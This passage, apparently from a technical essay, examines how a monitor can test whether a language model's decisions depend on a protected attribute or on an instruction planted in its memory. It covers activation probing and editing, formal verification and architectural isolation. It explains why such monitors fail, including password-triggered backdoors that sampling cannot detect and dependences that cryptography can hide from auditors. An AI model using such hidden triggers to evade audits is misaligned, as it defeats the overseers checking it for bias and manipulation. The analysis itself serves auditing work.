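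### Holding activations fixed

A successful probe is weak evidence partly because activations preserve almost everything in the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that, with probability one, a standard language model gives any two different prompts different final activations at the last token. The model predicts its next token from these activations.

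The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same activations, and the researchers show that gradient descent doesn't change this.

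They also compared 100,000 prompts (about 5 billion pairs) and found no match in any model or layer. Their algorithm exactly recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small, using one layer's activations at every position.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. A layer of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 2^65,536 possible states. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than that, so some of them must share a state. Such pairs are extremely hard to find by chance. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found none in large sets of prompts at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and only a modest number at 4 bits.

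A monitor can't detect discrimination by holding the activations H fixed and testing whether O still depends on S. O and S are conditionally independent given H for every model, including one that rejects every woman. H almost always identifies the whole prompt, so once H is known, S has only one possible value. Even if S had several, the model computes the next token from H, so S would add no information about O.

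Any dependence such a test finds for the next token is a false positive, like those in Thams and Lundborg's experiment with activations. Because activations almost never repeat, this is effectively the continuous case again, where no valid test has power.

Conditioning on only a few features of the activations, as Teneggi and Sulam do with concepts in images, avoids the first problem because S can still vary. They also show that geometry can't replace the test, since a linear classifier's output can depend statistically on a concept even when the classifier's weights are at right angles to the concept's direction. This can happen because other parts of the embedding vary with the concept.

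### Editing activations

To find out whether a model uses what a probe has found, the monitor can change the activations and see whether the output changes. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender in four open-weight hiring models. For each attribute, they took the difference between the average activations for two groups, such as prompts about men and prompts about women. They rescaled this difference to get a direction u of length one, then replaced every activation h by

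h − (h·u − b) × u.

Here h·u is the position of h along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If prompts about men average 3 along u and prompts about women average 1, the edit moves every activation to 2 along u and leaves all other directions unchanged. They applied it at every token and layer.

Before the edit, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The edit reduced every difference to below 2.5 points, and usually to below 1. It also reduced the models' preference for candidates linked to historically Black colleges, although the researchers had derived the directions from a separate set of invented scenarios. This is fairly good evidence that the preference came partly from the race the models inferred, and not only from the colleges' prestige or region.

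It lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings where the models had been unbiased, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points.

Removing the average gap doesn't make each decision independent of gender. Gender could still help some applicants and hurt others. The edit also changes only one of thousands of directions for each attribute, and the model may encode the same information elsewhere or in a nonlinear form.

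An edit may also change more than the monitor intended. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) steered one concept at a time using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can interpret. Each edit changed its target but also affected unrelated concepts. If an edit to "gender" also changes how the model represents seniority, the monitor can't tell from a changed decision which of the two mattered.

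Another problem is that an edit can put the model in a state that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common editing methods often do this. In a small worked example, they try to turn an input of class B into one of class A. One unit in their network has an activity of

h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

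if this is positive, and 0 otherwise. It is 0 for every natural input in the example. The average difference between the two classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the class B state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit's activity becomes 0.5. This alone switches the output to A. The edit produces the expected answer, but through a unit that no natural input uses. Grant and colleagues also show that an edit can seem harmless in one context and change the model's behaviour in another.

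Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily editing methods find such routes. They planted hidden pathways, inactive on all the test prompts, in four language models. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping its value between two prompts also swaps their answers. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of the method's successes ran mainly through planted pathways that pushed units outside their normal range. The edited states were no further from natural ones than when the edit worked for the right reason, so measuring this distance didn't help tell the two cases apart.

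Experiments with planted pathways do not measure how often similar pathways occur naturally. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits relied on units outside their normal range, but the same check caught at most 2.6% of planted cases in which each unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination of units was unusual. When Liu and Chen barred the search from the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the search's successes on a grammar task looked suspicious.

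When S is a separate part of the prompt, changing the prompt gives better evidence than editing activations, because the model then computes all its activations normally. Activation edits are most useful for attributes the model infers, which the monitor can't change in the text without changing much else.

### The computational problem

A monitor with the weights, the code and the random seed has the exact function f in O = f(S, C, U). It has nothing left to estimate, so the statistical hardness results no longer apply. In principle it can try every possible prompt with and without the planted instruction, and the remaining problem is the amount of computation this takes.

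Let c be a string of bits and F a circuit that answers yes (1) or no (0) for each c. Consider a model that computes

g(s, c) = s AND F(c).

If F(c) = 1 for some c, changing s from 0 to 1 at that c changes the output from 0 to 1, so g depends on s. If F(c) = 0 for every c, the output is always 0 and g does not depend on s. Deciding whether g depends on s is therefore the same as deciding whether any c makes F output 1. This is the satisfiability problem, and no known method solves all its cases quickly. If c has 100 bits, checking every value at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

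Satisfiability is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proof of "yes". Whether a circuit depends on s is also in NP, because a value of c at which changing s changes the output proves dependence, and checking it takes two runs. Deciding dependence is therefore NP-complete. Certifying independence is the opposite problem, so it is coNP-complete. Unless NP equals coNP, which few computer scientists expect, some circuits that don't depend on s have no short proof of their independence.

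The result carries over to neural networks. Many use a function called ReLU, where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For inputs of 0 and 1, such a network can reproduce any circuit:

- NOT a = 1 − a
- a AND b = ReLU(a + b − 1)
- a OR b = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

Paired queries can still bound the share of prompts on which S matters, because the 3/n limit also holds for g. But sampling can't distinguish a share of one in 2^100 from zero. A model that follows planted instructions only when the prompt contains a secret password has this form, with F checking the password.

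The hardness result is also about the worst case. If every weight leading from s is zero, a monitor can see at once that the output does not depend on s, and modern solvers handle many large practical satisfiability problems. A developer can build a model that is easy to audit, or can hide a dependence by choosing a hard F. Cryptographic work shows that some dependences can be infeasible to find even for someone with all the weights.

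### Proving independence for a small network

A formal verifier makes two copies of a network, gives them the same C but different values of S, and searches for a C at which their decisions differ. If the search finishes without finding one, it proves that S does not affect the decision when C is held fixed.

As an example, let x be an applicant's years of experience, from 0 to 10, and s the gender field, 0 or 1. A tiny network computes

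score = ReLU(x + s − 4) − ReLU(x + s − 6)

and invites anyone with a score of at least 1. The verifier finds x = 4.5, where the score is 0.5 for s = 0 and 1.5 for s = 1, so changing the field reverses the decision. If the verifier considers only applicants with at least seven years of experience, both ReLU terms are always positive. The score is then (x + s − 4) − (x + s − 6) = 2 whatever the values of x and s, which proves that the field never matters for them.

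A faster method, which bounds each unit separately, fails here. For applicants with seven to ten years of experience, the first term lies between 3 and 7 and the second between 1 and 5. These bounds show only that the score lies between −2 and 6, which doesn't determine the decision. To get an exact answer, the verifier has to consider which units are active. With 100 units that could each be active or inactive, there are up to 2^100 cases, although a good solver can rule out many at once.

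Researchers have used such methods to prove fairness properties of small networks that score tables of applicant data. A language model has far more units and inputs. For free text, the monitor would also have to define which pairs of applications differ only in gender.

### Keeping an input away from the decision

A company can avoid the search by keeping S out of the part of the system that makes the decision. If an assistant chooses a supplier in a separate step that receives only the user's question and a list of suppliers, an instruction planted in its memory can't affect the choice. This is true whatever the model's weights are, so nobody needs to test the model for this dependence.

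A drawback is that the assistant also loses useful memories, such as the user's budget or location. As a compromise, one model could read the memory and fill in a form with four possible budgets and ten regions, and a second model could choose the supplier from the form. The form has 40 possible values, so the memory can convey at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, of information about the choice. But favouring a sponsor may take only one bit. If the sponsor is the only expensive supplier, a planted instruction could succeed by making the first model report a high budget.

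The guarantee also requires that S have no other way to affect the decision. For example, a planted instruction might influence the user's question if the assistant rewrites the question before passing it on. An auditor has to check the surrounding software and confirm that the company actually runs the design it submitted.

Removing the field for a protected attribute is easy, but proxies such as college affiliations remain, and a proof about the field doesn't cover them. Removing every proxy can also remove legitimate information. In the earlier example of 1,000 applications, the licence the job called for was also a proxy for gender. The model invited 350 people, of whom 300 had a licence. If the employer hid the licence and chose 350 people at random, only about 175 would have one.

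For a retrieved document, the guarantee required is the opposite, that the answer comes from the document. Software can ensure this by having the model select a passage and then copying it word for word into the answer. The user then gets a quotation instead of an explanation, and combining several documents in one answer becomes harder. The model may still use its memory to choose the passage.
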